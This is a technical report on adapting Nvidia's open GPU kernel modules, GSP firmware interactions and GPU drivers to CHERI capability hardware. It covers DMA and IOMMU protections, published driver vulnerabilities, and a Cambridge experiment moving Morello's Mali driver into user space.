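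The change itself takes few lines, but checking what the new definition of `NvUPtr` affects is more work. Any structure with an `NvUPtr` field gets bigger, which is harmless if only the modules use it. For instance, the driver's internal tree nodes would grow from 40 bytes to 80 because each contains three pointers, and the modules would only need recompiling. But a structure shared with `libcuda` or the GSP firmware has to keep its present layout.

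Nvidia's programmers know this kind of problem from their own hardware. The driver exchanges 64-bit numbers with a 32-bit processor on the GPU, and the compilers for the two align such numbers differently. The header includes a special type for these numbers because, according to a comment, the difference would otherwise corrupt the messages between the driver and the processor.

The memory-pool problem from the database ports would also need attention wherever Nvidia's code hands out pieces of larger blocks.

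### Memory that moves to the GPU and back

Debian's copy of *uvm.go* lists the ioctl numbers for the shared-memory module, `nvidia-uvm.ko`. Most are plain numbers, such as 23 and 24, that don't include a structure size. If a structure changed, the command number would stay the same, so it couldn't be used to detect the change.

Much of the module's code should port easily because it tracks address ranges and page tables, and an address that no code uses as a pointer can remain an integer.

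Moving pages is harder because Nvidia's GPU memory has nowhere to keep CHERI's tags. The module can copy a page from host memory to GPU memory, let the GPU work on it, and copy it back. With heterogeneous memory management, another feature that requires the open modules, it can do this to memory that an application got from an ordinary `malloc`. If the page held a pure-capability program's pointers, they would come back with the right addresses but no tags, and the program would crash the next time it used one.

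The module could record the tags before moving a page and restore them afterwards, provided the GPU had not changed the pointers. It could also refuse to move pages that contain capabilities. Someone would have to write either solution from scratch, and the compiler would not warn that it was missing. Legacy programs are unaffected because they do not use capabilities.

### Keeping up with Nvidia's releases

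A port is only useful for as long as someone maintains it. Debian's comparison of two releases gives an idea of the work involved, even for a branch that mainly receives fixes. Between 535.247.01 and 535.261.03, Nvidia changed 37 files and added or removed about 600 lines, not counting Debian's packaging files. Around 60% of these lines were in the Linux layer. The changed files included code for mapping memory and moving pages, which a CHERI port would also have changed. One line changed in a header that defines data the modules share with the GSP firmware.

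The update also fixed two publicly listed vulnerabilities. Nvidia released it in July 2025, and the package for Debian 12 is dated December, although Debian only had to adapt the packaging and a few small patches. The maintainer of a CHERI version would have to merge each release, check every changed structure and test the result, while attackers could read about the bugs still in the old version.

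It would help if Nvidia accepted the CHERI changes. Nvidia takes patches from outsiders who sign a contributor agreement, but it publishes the code as snapshots of a shared internal codebase, so accepted patches may not appear as separate changes. It also advises against large reformatting. Small corrections, such as using `uintptr_t` for pointer-sized integers, seem most likely to be accepted because they make no difference on ordinary machines.

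### A rough estimate

The size of the source tree changes from release to release, so these estimates are per million lines. At the rate in the KDE desktop study, 0.026%, a port would change about 260 lines. At the rate for CheriBSD's kernel, which is between 0.17% and 0.8% depending on the kernel's assumed size, it would change 1,700 to 8,000.

The top of that range is probably too high, because CheriBSD's developers had to change the core of a kernel, while Nvidia's modules would run inside an already converted one. Nvidia's tree also contains a lot of machine-generated code, which raises the line count but may not add new kinds of problem. The bottom of the range is probably too low, because a desktop program rarely exchanges pointers with a closed library or shares memory with a device. A total in the high hundreds or low thousands per million lines seems reasonable.

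The estimate is not based on an actual CHERI build of the modules. It also omits the tag problem in shared memory and barely covers testing, which needs a CHERI machine with an Nvidia GPU, the matching firmware and some way to run the closed `libcuda`. A developer could replace part of the guesswork without a GPU by compiling `src` for CHERI and counting the errors and warnings.

### Nova, the Rust driver

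Linux developers are also writing a separate driver for Nvidia GPUs, called Nova, in Rust. It is part of the main Linux source tree and relies on Nvidia's GSP firmware, so it supports Turing and later GPUs. For those GPUs, it is meant to succeed Nouveau, an older open driver that relied heavily on reverse engineering.

Nova was still at an early stage in Linux 6.18, released in late 2025. Debian's copy of *nova_drm.h*, which defines the driver's interface to programs, opens with a warning not to use the interface because it exists only for testing.

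The Rust compiler prevents many memory errors, but a driver still needs sections marked `unsafe` to access device registers and share memory with the GPU. Rust also cannot stop a bug in the surrounding C kernel from overwriting Nova's data. CHERI could catch some errors in both the `unsafe` sections and the C code.

To build Nova for CHERI, developers would need a Rust compiler with several abilities:

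- It has to treat the size of a pointer and the size of an address as different things. Rust programmers use the integer type `usize` for lengths and often for addresses too, and a pointer converted to a 64-bit `usize` and back would lose its tag. Newer Rust functions can change a pointer's address without this round trip, but the code has to use them.
- It has to follow the same pure-capability ABI as the C compiler, because Nova constantly calls C functions in the kernel. The tool that generates Rust descriptions of C structures must know about 16-byte pointers as well.
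- It has to keep up with the versions and features of Rust that Linux requires. Researchers have built experimental Rust compilers for Morello, but a kernel driver needs one that someone maintains.

The Linux kernel's *DRM Driver uAPI* documentation calls the use of a pointer in an old Intel request a "mistake" and tells graphics driver developers to use a fixed 64-bit integer instead, because pointer sizes differ between 32-bit and 64-bit programs. If Nova follows this advice, its structures will keep the same layout on CHERI, but the kernel will receive bare addresses, as it does from `libcuda`. Passing capabilities instead would require wider fields.

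Nova would not run the current CUDA software, even if it worked well on CHERI. The closed `libcuda` sends requests in the format used by Nvidia's own modules, and outsiders cannot change it to use Nova. Nova would be useful for AI servers only if different user-space software ran on top of it or if Nvidia decided to support it.

### What outside researchers found in the code

The bugs that Quarkslab reported in 2025 show how publishing the modules helps people look for vulnerabilities. Quarkslab's Bastide (2025) examined the ioctls that allocate and manage memory. Nvidia intends them for its own closed libraries, but the published headers describe the structures, so Bastide could call the driver directly from an unprivileged program.

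Two bugs in Nvidia's kernel modules together let a local user read and write kernel memory on a test laptop. The first made the shared-memory module follow a null pointer when a program tried to map memory that belonged to no GPU. The resulting crash exposed the second, in which the main module kept a pointer to a kernel stack after Linux had freed it.

Compiling the modules for CHERI would not have removed either bug. The null pointer would still have caused a crash. The leftover stack pointer would also have remained valid in a kernel that doesn't revoke stale capabilities, such as CheriBSD's. But the attack relied on filling the freed memory with made-up addresses for the kernel to follow. On a CHERI processor those addresses would have had no tags, so the attacker would have needed to find genuine capabilities to put there.

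Because the source is public, Quarkslab could also examine Nvidia's fix. Nvidia had added a safer function but seemed to use it in only one place. Quarkslab said other code with the old pattern might still be vulnerable after a crash, though it had not tested this.

Nvidia and Quarkslab disagreed about when to disclose the bugs, even though the code was open. Quarkslab reported them in June 2025, and Nvidia asked for a delay until mid-January 2026, according to the disclosure timeline that mustache_kimono quotes in *A kernel stack use-after-free*. Quarkslab objected that this went well past the usual 90 days. It offered a shorter extension in exchange for more information about the affected products and the fixes, then published in October.

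Use-after-free bugs continue to appear. Mondoo's *CVE-2026-24187* records one, with a severity of 8.8 out of 10, in Nvidia's Linux display driver and says it could let an attacker gain privileges or run code.

### What publication changed

Publishing the modules made several things possible:

- Linux distributions can build and sign the modules themselves.
- Developers can recompile them with their own compiler options, adapt them to another operating system, or begin a CHERI port without asking Nvidia.
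- Nouveau's developers can use the source as a reference.
- Researchers can study the ioctl interface, find bugs in the code behind it and check Nvidia's repairs.

Other things stayed the same:

- Only Nvidia can recompile the closed components, and the modules work only with `libcuda` and GSP firmware from the same release.
- Nvidia decides which outside patches it accepts, and can change the structures in any release.
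- A CHERI build of the modules would still have to accept plain 64-bit addresses from `libcuda`.

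## The closed firmware on the GPU

Nvidia's published kernel modules pass much of their work to closed firmware that runs on the GPU System Processor (GSP), a core included in Nvidia GPUs since the Turing generation of 2018. Recompiling the host's software for CHERI does not change this firmware, so the security of a CHERI host depends partly on how much host memory the firmware can access.

### What the GSP does

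Besides the cores that do the arithmetic, a GPU contains many small control processors. Nvidia began replacing its older design, Falcon, with RISC-V in 2016 and now ships 10 to 40 RISC-V cores in each chipset, according to AdaCore's *Proving Safety at Scale* (2025), an account of a conference talk by two Nvidia engineers.

The GSP starts up the GPU and manages its resources, which driver code on the host processor used to do. HotHardware's *Why NVIDIA Just Quietly Unlocked A GPU Feature* gives checking the pointers and bounds in GPU commands as Nvidia's example of a task that suits such a processor. Nvidia says it moved work there because a processor on the GPU can access the hardware with less delay. But it also says that start-up and waking from power-saving modes are slower with the open modules than with the proprietary modules running without the GSP.

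Nvidia gradually made GSP firmware the default. *Chapter 41. GSP Firmware*, from Nvidia's driver release 470, lists only "a few select products" as using the GSP by default. According to *Chapter 44. GSP Firmware*, from release 575, every GPU that supports the firmware uses it by default. Owners of Blackwell and later GPUs can't move the work back to the host, because these GPUs depend on the open modules, which need the GSP.

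The firmware is large. In release 515.43.04, from 2022, it was a 39 MB RISC-V program with separate data for several GPU generations, according to the technical blog threedots.ovh. Debian's GSP package for release 550.163.01 takes up 61 MB. Arch Linux's *linux-firmware-nvidia 20261124-1* (November 2026) takes up 104 MB, but it also covers Nvidia's other chips. Both packages contain more than one program because Nvidia now supplies separate files for different groups of GPUs.

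### How the kernel module sends a request

Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, studied this traffic on an H100 GPU in Confidential Computing mode. They could not inspect the firmware, so they added logging to the published kernel modules and recorded the messages. In outline, a request works like this:

1. The kernel module writes a command and its parameters into a queue in host memory that the GPU can also access.
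2. The GSP fetches the command and carries it out.
3. The GSP writes its reply into a second queue, and the kernel module reads it.

Gu and colleagues decoded 1,588 types of command. In this mode the kernel module also has the GSP copy blocks of data to and from the GPU's protected memory. The team counted 453 such reads and 3,941 such writes during the lifetime of one virtual machine.

A CHERI build of the kernel module would make the host's side of this exchange safer. If faulty firmware sent a reply with a false length, the bounds on the module's buffer would stop the module from copying data past the buffer's end.

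### Who can sign the firmware

Nvidia signs the GSP firmware, and the GPU checks the signature before running it. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes the process on Hopper and Blackwell GPUs:

1. The FSP, a dedicated security processor, starts from code fixed in the chip as soon as the GPU has power.
2. The host driver tells the FSP where to find a small loader in memory, and supplies a hash, a public key and a signature for it.
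3. The FSP verifies the loader and starts it.
4. The loader verifies the main GSP program and starts that.

Ampere GPUs use a longer sequence that runs through another security processor, SEC2.

To run a CHERI version of the firmware, outsiders would therefore need Nvidia's signature and a GSP core with capability instructions, as well as the published source code. AdaCore lists pointer masking and a DMA filter as examples of Nvidia's custom RISC-V extensions, but not CHERI.

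Customers who use Confidential Computing can at least check which firmware their GPU is running. The GPU produces a signed report with 64 measurement records, and verification software compares their hashes with reference values from Nvidia. A match shows that Nvidia approved the firmware, but it may still contain bugs.

### The 2022 criticism

When Nvidia published its kernel modules in May 2022, Hector Martin of Asahi Linux complained that the company had moved most of the driver into firmware and made the open part call into it. According to PC Gamer's *Nvidia's moved most of the code to firmware*, Martin counted almost 900 functions in a 34 MB file and thought patents and licensing agreements might explain the decision.

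The usual reply is that every modern GPU depends on closed firmware. *Why the open source driver release from NVIDIA is so important for Linux?* (2022), a Red Hat employee's blog post from the day of the release, welcomes it as a first step but says that much of any modern graphics driver is in firmware and user-space code. Hackaday's *NVIDIA Releases Drivers With Openness Flavor* (2022) says all GPUs load some firmware but calls Nvidia's "hefty" because it contains many features that AMD and Intel put in their Linux kernel drivers.

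Martin may have overstated how much code Nvidia moved. *Open Source?* (cypherpunks2, 2025), a reader's comment on the Linux news site LWN, describes the open module as having most of the same code as the proprietary one, except for parts that control the GPU at a low level. This fits Nvidia's statement that both versions come from the same source. But the GPU cannot run without those low-level parts, and outsiders cannot change them, so the complaint about control is fair.

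Moving closed code to the GPU benefits a CHERI host. A closed kernel module runs with the kernel's access to memory, and outsiders can't recompile it to use capabilities. On the GPU, the same code can reach host memory only by DMA, which the host can restrict.

### A DMA write into host memory

The GPU's control processors can read and write host memory through their own DMA engines, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)*. A unit inside the GPU filters these transfers, but it cannot be relied on to protect the host if the GPU is untrusted.

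Arm's Morello is the only CHERI system with a working GPU, a Mali model built into the main chip. Suppose an attacker has taken over the software controlling a GPU like this and wants to replace a pointer in the host's kernel:

1. The host driver gives the GPU the address of a buffer as a plain integer.
2. The attacker's code ignores that address and sends a 16-byte write to a different one, where the kernel has stored a capability. The write carries an address and data, but no tag.
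3. The memory system stores the 16 bytes and clears the tag. This happens even if the bytes are an exact copy of a valid capability.
4. The kernel later tries to use the pointer, and the processor raises an exception.

The attacker can crash the kernel this way but cannot give it a forged pointer. Morello's GPU clears tags when it writes, as Metzger, Markettos and colleagues confirm in *Deprivileging Low-Level GPU Drivers Efficiently with User-Space Processes and CHERI Compartments*. The University of Cambridge describes the same behaviour for the chip's other DMA devices.

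An Nvidia card would connect through PCIe, the standard link for expansion cards. Arm's *Morello SoC (WIP)* (2019), an early diagram of the chip, notes that PCIe can't carry capability tags, so the card should be unable to create a capability.

Markettos, Baldwin and colleagues (2020) say in *Position Paper* that the hardware must not only clear tags on writes but also keep devices out of the memory where it stores the tags, and should ideally discard any old copies of an overwritten capability from the processor's caches.

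They also stress that tags do not protect ordinary data. Without some other restriction, a device can request any address it likes:

| What the GPU accesses | Effect of reading it | Effect of overwriting it |
|---|---|---|
| A stored capability | Reveals an address and bounds, but gives no usable pointer | Makes the capability invalid |
| Model weights or an encryption key | Reveals the secret | Corrupts it |
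| A user ID, length or permission flag | Reveals the value | Can change what the kernel allows, for example by giving a process administrator rights |
| Machine code | Reveals the program | Can make the processor run the attacker's instructions |
| The processor's page tables | Reveals how memory is laid out | Can make a valid capability lead to different physical memory |

Overwriting machine code or page tables is especially dangerous. The attacker's instructions still could not forge a capability, but they could use any capability available to the code they replaced. If that code was part of a kernel, those capabilities may be enough to take over the machine.

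An attacker who wants model weights might not need access to host memory. Gu and colleagues point out that data must be unencrypted in the GPU's memory for the GPU to compute with it. The GSP can copy data out of that memory, even in Confidential Computing mode. Protection on the host can limit where compromised firmware sends the weights, but it cannot stop the firmware from reading them.

### What an IOMMU adds

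An IOMMU has a page table for each device, much as the processor has one for each program. The kernel adds entries for the pages that the GPU may use. When the GPU sends an address, the IOMMU either translates it into a physical address or blocks the request. The write to the kernel's pointer would fail unless the kernel had already mapped the page containing that pointer for the GPU.

Markettos and colleagues describe three weaknesses:

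- **It works in whole pages.** A page is typically 4,096 bytes. If a driver maps a page for a 256-byte buffer, the device can also reach the other 3,840 bytes.
- **It can be slow.** On Intel's design, looking up an address that is not in the IOMMU's cache can take six memory accesses. A busy network driver that made a new mapping for every packet might create and remove millions a second.
- **It may withdraw access late.** Removing an old entry from the cache is slow, so systems often do it in the background. For a short time, a device may still be able to use memory that the kernel has given to something else.

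The performance problem is probably smaller for AI workloads, which tend to keep the same large buffers for a long time.

Metzger and colleagues note that some systems lack an IOMMU, and that a hypervisor may prevent the guest operating system from using one. Where an IOMMU is available, the system must also configure it correctly. If a bug in Nvidia's kernel module makes the kernel map the wrong page, the IOMMU will allow the GPU to use that page. Recompiling the module for CHERI would help by making it harder for an attacker to take over the code that requests mappings.

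Markettos and colleagues propose a more precise alternative, a *capability lookup table*. The driver puts a capability for each buffer into a numbered slot in the table. It then gives the device a 64-bit address made from the slot number and an offset:

```text
device address = [ slot number | offset ]
memory address = address in that slot's capability + offset
```

Hardware on the host allows the access only if the result is within the capability's bounds. A 40-bit offset would leave room for about 16.8 million buffers of up to 1 TiB each. The bounds could be exact to the byte for small buffers, and the driver could withdraw access by clearing one slot.

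This could work with closed GPU firmware because the device would still handle only ordinary integers. Nvidia's driver would need changes to supply addresses in the new format. The proposal compares designs on paper, so its speed on a real GPU server is unknown.

### Transfers that bypass the processor

AI clusters move a lot of data without involving the host processor. RDMA (remote direct memory access) lets a network card read or write another machine's memory without either machine's processor copying the data. One of Nvidia's kernel modules extends this to GPU memory. GPUs can also exchange data over direct links such as Nvidia's NVLink.

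Randal and colleagues list RDMA as a research topic for CHERI Linux and call for careful analysis of its effect on tags. They also suggest that programmable network cards should ideally have their own CHERI processors. Markettos and colleagues' analysis excludes clusters that share memory over InfiniBand, a fast network.

When an RDMA transfer writes to host memory, the hardware must clear the tags there, as it does when a local GPU writes. A capability copied from another machine should arrive without a tag, because its address would refer to something different on the new machine. Programs that send structures containing pointers would have to rebuild those pointers after each transfer.

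Freed memory is a harder problem because CheriBSD can't search a network card or GPU for integer addresses when it revokes a program's stale capabilities. Unless the software also cancels the device's access, the device could overwrite memory that the program has since reused.

Neither CHERI's tags nor the host's IOMMU protects transfers over a direct link between GPUs, so the GPUs' own hardware and firmware have to do it. A network card and a GPU on the same PCIe switch may also be able to exchange data without going through the IOMMU, depending on how the server is configured. A compromised GPU might therefore be able to attack the devices connected to it even if every host processor used CHERI.

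### How Nvidia hardens its firmware

Nvidia has rewritten some of its most sensitive firmware in SPARK, a subset of the Ada programming language. Programmers state what each part of a program requires and guarantees, and software tools try to prove that the code meets those conditions. The tools can also prove before the code runs that no input will make it overflow a buffer, whereas CHERI catches overflows as they happen.

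Most of the details come from *Adoption of SPARK Ushers in a New Era in Security-Critical Software Development*, a case study by AdaCore, which sells the SPARK tools. Nvidia ran a trial in the last quarter of 2018. In three months, a small team converted nearly all the code of two security programs from C to SPARK. One acted as a root of trust for code on other security processors, and the other resized protected regions of memory.

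Nvidia began using SPARK for selected firmware in 2019. It had five developers trained in the language at the end of 2018 and more than 50 by the second quarter of 2022. By then, Nvidia had used SPARK for many components of the GPU firmware image, including checks on the image's authenticity, and for parts of the boot code built into its chips.

Nvidia's Sundaram confirms in the company blog post *Maximum Security Vision* that Nvidia uses Ada and SPARK in "certain firmware elements". The evidence of benefits is weaker. One Nvidia manager told AdaCore that about 70% of common vulnerabilities cannot occur in SPARK code, and an engineer saw no loss of performance compared with C. These comments come from satisfied customers in a vendor's marketing material, and AdaCore does not compare the number of bugs before and after the change.

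Adam Zabrocki and Marko Mitic of Nvidia described further protections at the DEF CON security conference in 2025. According to AdaCore, these include a purpose-built separation kernel, which isolates programs from each other, and Nvidia's own secure boot system. Mitic said that Nvidia uses SPARK only where it matters most. SPARK code can call functions written in C, but the tools can prove only that it calls them correctly, so engineers still have to test what the C functions do.

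The main GSP program is probably still mostly C, although Nvidia has not published a breakdown. The SPARK components that AdaCore names mainly handle booting and security, and Nvidia usually chooses small programs to convert. The GSP program is tens of megabytes and took over work from a driver written in C. Secure boot would not stop an attacker from exploiting a memory bug in it, because the vulnerable program would have a valid Nvidia signature.

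## The Mali GPU on Morello: a reverse-engineered driver and an isolation experiment

Morello's Mali-G76 is a mobile GPU, far smaller than anything Nvidia sells for AI servers, but its driver is the nearest thing to a precedent. Outsiders reverse-engineered Mali GPUs and wrote an open driver. A Cambridge engineer then ported it to FreeBSD, and it runs as pure-capability code in CheriBSD. Other Cambridge researchers have since used it to test whether a CHERI machine can safely run a GPU driver that contains malicious code.

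### How Mali got an open driver

Arm splits its Mali driver much as Nvidia now splits its own. The kernel part is open source, but the user-space part, which turns graphics calls into GPU instructions, is a closed binary. According to Bukin (2021), who wrote the FreeBSD kernel driver, the closed binaries exist only for Linux and tie users to a specific version of the kernel and display software.

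The open replacement, Panfrost, began in 2017 as a summer project by Alyssa Rosenzweig, a mathematics student. Rosenzweig and other volunteers traced what Arm's closed library and open kernel driver did, worked out the GPU's instructions and commands, and wrote a new user-space driver inside Mesa, the open-source library that implements OpenGL and similar interfaces. *A helping Arm for Panfrost* (Stone, 2023) describes the project's later history from the point of view of Collabora, the consultancy that did most of that work. Collabora hired Rosenzweig in 2019 and funded the project, and Panfrost first ran the GNOME desktop that year. Arm began supporting the project in 2020 and committed to longer-term backing in 2023.

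The Panfrost volunteers started with an older generation of Mali GPUs called Midgard. Morello's GPU belongs to the next generation, Bifrost, which Stone describes as novel and difficult to write a driver for. Stone credits Arm with the support Collabora needed to bring the Bifrost driver to production quality, and Bukin adds that Arm supplied documentation and helped get the kernel driver into Linux. Panfrost shows that outsiders can get a closed GPU working, but they had Arm's help in making the driver reliable for Morello's generation.

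An earlier project without such backing went more slowly. Luc Verhaegen started Lima, a driver for still older Mali GPUs, in 2012. The work stopped in 2013, another developer took it up in 2017, and Mesa accepted the finished driver in 2019.

Arm could have recompiled its own closed driver for Morello, since it had the source. Nicholson (2022) explains in *Software enablement and the Morello Technology Demonstrator* that Arm chose Panfrost instead to let the public develop the software and to avoid relying on proprietary drivers. If Arm had used the closed driver, university researchers could not have made most of their later changes.

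### The FreeBSD port

Bukin began the FreeBSD kernel driver in November 2020 and had a Mali GPU working about six months later. Morello boards were not yet available, so Bukin developed the driver on a board with a Rockchip processor and a Midgard GPU. Bukin spent most of the six months on the board's display hardware and on bugs in other drivers.

The hardest part of Panfrost itself was the GPU's memory management unit (MMU), which translates the addresses that GPU programs use into physical ones. Its page tables look almost like those of an Arm processor, but Bukin discovered along the way that one flag has the opposite meaning, some permission bits don't match, and the control registers work quite differently.

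The resulting driver is small. Programs communicate with it through seven kinds of ioctl request, and Metzger and colleagues counted 3,209 lines of code in CheriBSD's version.

It also has few maintainers. FreeBSD's developers closed a request to add Panfrost to the main source tree because a separate version already existed. In August 2025, one user who had imported the code from CheriBSD wrote in *Re: Status of the Panfrost driver* (2025) that it "somehow works" on two families of Rockchip boards. On those boards, free memory gradually breaks up into pieces too small for the driver, and only a restart fixes this. This is one person's experience on hardware without an IOMMU, but it suggests the kind of problem a driver can have when it is maintained mainly for a research project.

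### Wider pointers in Linux's graphics interface

While Cambridge worked on CheriBSD, Arm was adapting Linux. Arm's Morello Linux has a hybrid kernel. Most of the kernel's own pointers are still integers, but pure-capability programs can pass it capabilities in system calls.

Arm's Brodsky writes in the notes for the April 2024 release that the kernel now uses a program's own capability whenever it reads or writes that program's memory. If the capability is invalid, the system call fails. Older programs still pass 64-bit addresses, which the kernel function `compat_ptr` converts to capabilities, as Brodsky explains in a separate patch. A CHERI version of Nvidia's modules would need the same kind of conversion for requests from the closed `libcuda`.

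Converting the graphics interface took extra work because its requests contain pointers. Linux's *Direct Rendering Manager* (DRM) is the part of the kernel that GPU drivers share, and programs normally reach it through the `libdrm` library. One DRM request, which fetches the properties of a display object, has two pointers and three 32-bit numbers. It takes up 32 bytes with 64-bit pointers and 48 bytes with capabilities.

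In November 2023, Haitzler (2023), another Arm engineer, reported on the Morello Linux mailing list that all of DRM's test programs passed in both pure-capability and older 64-bit form. Kevin Brodsky worried in his reply that existing Arm programs would probably stop working, because the wider structures would change the size recorded in each ioctl's command number.

But Haitzler was already running Debian's unmodified DRM packages on the new kernel without trouble, and looked into why. DRM ignores the size when it chooses the function to handle a request, and uses only a shorter number inside the command, such as `0xA0` for the request that lists a display's resources. Brodsky then noticed that DRM also uses the size to decide how many bytes to copy, so the kernel copies 32 bytes from an old program and 48 from a new one, and sends both requests to the same function. That function only has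 to check which kind of program made the request and read the fields accordingly.

The driver for MMC memory cards did need a change. Arm's engineers first hard-coded the old size, 72 bytes, into its command number. In April 2024 Akram Ahmad proposed replacing this with separate handling for older programs, which is Linux's usual method.

Nvidia's modules would need something closer to the memory-card solution, because they use a request's size to tell two of their structures apart.

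Haitzler (2024) submitted the DRM changes the following April as three patches, which added 458 lines and removed 146 across 16 files. One patch preserves the tags when the kernel copies a request to or from a program, because an ordinary copy would lose them. The patches cover the requests that `libdrm`'s test tools make, and they need a matching pure-capability version of `libdrm`.

Haitzler used "32" in the names of the new code for older 64-bit programs because Linux's existing compatibility code was written for 32-bit programs. Brodsky preferred accurate names, but Haitzler replied that renaming the existing code would add many irrelevant differences to every comparison with ordinary Linux and make the modified kernel harder to maintain.

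The work was incomplete when Frascino (2024) summarised it that month in *Morello Linux Technical Update*. Older Arm programs could use DRM fully, but the pure-capability interface was only partly implemented and tested. Arm's engineers had built the user-space graphics software up to kmscube, a simple program that draws a rotating cube. Frascino asked for help on eight of the slides.

Other developers have since used Arm's code as the basis for a fully pure-capability Linux kernel. *CHERI Linux* (Shaw, 2025) reports that by April 2025 this kernel differed from its starting point by 115,253 added lines and 17,312 removed lines, across 4,133 files. CheriBSD's developers changed 16,850 lines when they converted their kernel. The comparison is rough because the Linux total probably includes Arm's earlier work and support for new processors, while the CheriBSD figure covers a single conversion.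 By either count, the few hundred lines for DRM are a tiny share of the work.

### What a malicious driver can do on a CHERI kernel

The Cambridge experiment starts from a kernel in which every pointer is a capability. Metzger and colleagues assume that this has stopped many of the usual memory attacks and that attackers have moved to other methods.

The paper's hypothetical attacker wants to run code with the kernel's privileges. The attacker can either exploit an accidental bug in the GPU driver or put malicious code into the driver before customers receive it, for example by breaking into the vendor's build system or slipping a change into the source. The paper assumes that the GPU driver is malicious and the rest of the kernel is sound.

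CHERI alone does not stop the second kind of attack. When a program makes an ioctl call, the driver code that handles it can follow valid pointers to the calling process's user ID. Two lines of code can set that ID to zero, which gives the process administrator privileges. An attacker could hide the change by making those lines run only when a call uses a combination of parameters that no normal program sends. The code stays inside the bounds of every object it touches, so the processor does not raise an exception.

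GPU drivers are a good place to hide such code because they are so large; one in Linux has more than three million lines. Attackers also search them for accidental bugs. Google found that four of the nine previously unknown flaws that attackers used to gain privileges on Android in 2023 were in GPU drivers. Nobody outside the vendor can properly audit a closed-source driver.

The researchers considered dividing the kernel into compartments and putting the driver in one of them. This would have required adding security checks to many internal interfaces that were never designed for hostile callers, and would have made the kernel larger and more complicated. They moved the driver into user space instead, because the kernel already treats ordinary programs as potentially hostile.

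Microsoft ran graphics drivers in user space in early versions of Windows NT, then moved them into the kernel in version 4 because they were slow. Metzger and colleagues wanted to find out whether speed was still a good reason to keep graphics drivers in the kernel.

### Moving the driver out

The new driver is an ordinary program that runs in the background. Applications and Mesa run unmodified, although the system loads a small extra library with them that intercepts their requests. Running a job on the GPU now works like this:

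1. Mesa makes an ioctl call to submit the job. The extra library intercepts the call and sends its contents to the driver process through a local socket.
2. The driver process uses a new ioctl to put the job in the kernel's queue.
3. When the job reaches the front, the kernel wakes a waiting thread in the driver process, which writes to the GPU's registers to start the job.
4. The GPU finishes and interrupts the processor. A tiny program in the kernel acknowledges the interrupt, and the driver process handles the rest.

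The application still maps the GPU's buffers into its own memory and uses them directly, so the input data and results don't go through the socket.

Step 4 uses a tiny program because waking another process would be too slow for an urgent interrupt. The program is written in eBPF, a restricted language for code that runs inside a kernel. The researchers used a simpler interpreter than Linux's and gave it a capability for the GPU's registers only, so a malicious interrupt handler can't reach the kernel's memory.

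Metzger and colleagues left the GPU's page tables in the kernel because a driver that controlled them could map another program's memory for the GPU, then run a GPU program to copy out the contents. In the new design, a separate kernel component manages the tables and maps only memory that the kernel has allocated for GPU buffers. The driver process cannot call this component directly. The researchers propose that GPU vendors write such code and operating system vendors check it before shipping it.

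CHERI is most useful for controlling access to the GPU's registers, which appear to software as a range of memory addresses. The driver needs many of them, but a few control the page tables and would let the driver undo the protection. On an ordinary processor, the kernel can give a process access only to whole pages of registers, and safe and unsafe registers may share a page. A capability can end at any byte, so on Morello the kernel gives the driver one that ends just before the dangerous registers, which are at the top of the range.

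If the driver needs to change a register that it cannot safely access directly, the kernel can check the request and make the change for it.

The researchers counted the lines of code in each part:

| Component | Where it runs | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|
| Original Panfrost driver | Kernel | 3,209 |
| New driver process | User space | 2,790 |
| Page-table component | Kernel | 822 |
| General support for user-space GPU drivers | Kernel | 2,669 |
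| eBPF interpreter | Kernel | 1,020 |

This prototype makes the kernel larger, replacing 3,209 lines of code with 4,511. The design reduces privileged code only when the driver is large, because the general support and the interpreter can serve any GPU. With a driver of three million lines, the saving could be very large.

### A separate process or a shared address space

Metzger and colleagues built two variants of the driver process. In the first, the driver has its own address space, like any other Unix process, and the processor's page tables isolate it from the applications.

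In the second, CheriBSD's experimental *co-located processes* let the driver and its applications share one address space, with capabilities isolating them from each other. Each process starts with capabilities only for its own memory, so it has no valid pointer to the other addresses visible to it.

Sharing an address space saves time partly because a process can send a message by passing a capability for it instead of copying its contents. In a test with 10,000 messages, the total time stayed the same regardless of message size, whereas it rose with message size when the address spaces were separate.

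Second, the processor can switch between the two processes with less overhead. Morello appears to discard its record of a program's branches whenever it switches address spaces. In one small test, this and related effects made the separate processes use 12% more processor cycles.

Morello discards this information for security. A processor predicts which instructions will come next and starts running them early, and one program can sometimes manipulate those predictions to make another program leak secrets. Two processes that share an address space lose the protection that discarding the information provides. Metzger and colleagues designed an extra register that would limit how far the processor may run ahead, but they could not add it to a finished chip. They approximated its effect on performance by making the processor empty its pipeline of unfinished instructions at each switch. The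 overheads for the shared variant therefore describe a hypothetical, slightly improved Morello.

### The overheads

The researchers compared both variants with the Panfrost module running inside CheriBSD's pure-capability kernel. They measured how much longer each benchmark took:

| Benchmarks | Variant | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Separate process | 7.9% | 0.1% | 48.2% |
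| Compute | Shared address space | 6% | −0.2% | 36.6% |
| Graphics | Separate process | 5.5% | −0.2% | 12.6% |
| Graphics | Shared address space | 5% | 0.01% | 11.2% |

Only two of the 14 compute benchmarks had overheads above 20%. The other 12 were below 9%, and several were below 2%.

The paper explains the difference with a simple model. Let *s* be the number of jobs a program submits, *d* the time that the original driver spends on each, and *e* the extra time for each when the driver is in user space. All the remaining time, for computing on the GPU and the processor and for copying data, can go into one term, *w*:

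```text
time with kernel driver       = s × d + w
time with user-space driver   = s × (d + e) + w
overhead                      = s × e / (s × d + w)
```

Suppose a program submits 10,000 jobs, the kernel driver takes 20 microseconds for each, and the user-space driver takes 40 microseconds longer. These numbers are invented for illustration. If all the other work takes 1.8 seconds, the program needs 2 seconds with the kernel driver and 2.4 seconds with the user-space driver, an overhead of 20%. If each job involves ten times as much computation and copying, the totals become 18.2 and 18.6 seconds, and the extra 0.4 seconds is an overhead of 2.2%.

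The measurements fit this pattern. Gaussian, which solves systems of equations, and Myocyte, which simulates a heart cell, submit the most jobs for the amount of work they do and had the highest overheads. Overhead tracks the number of system calls much less closely. Hotspot3D had the largest increase in ioctl calls of any compute benchmark but hardly slowed down.

The model does not account for overlap between the driver's work and the GPU's. A program that submits its next job while the GPU is still busy with the last one can hide the driver's extra time, but Gaussian and Myocyte cannot because they wait for each job to finish.

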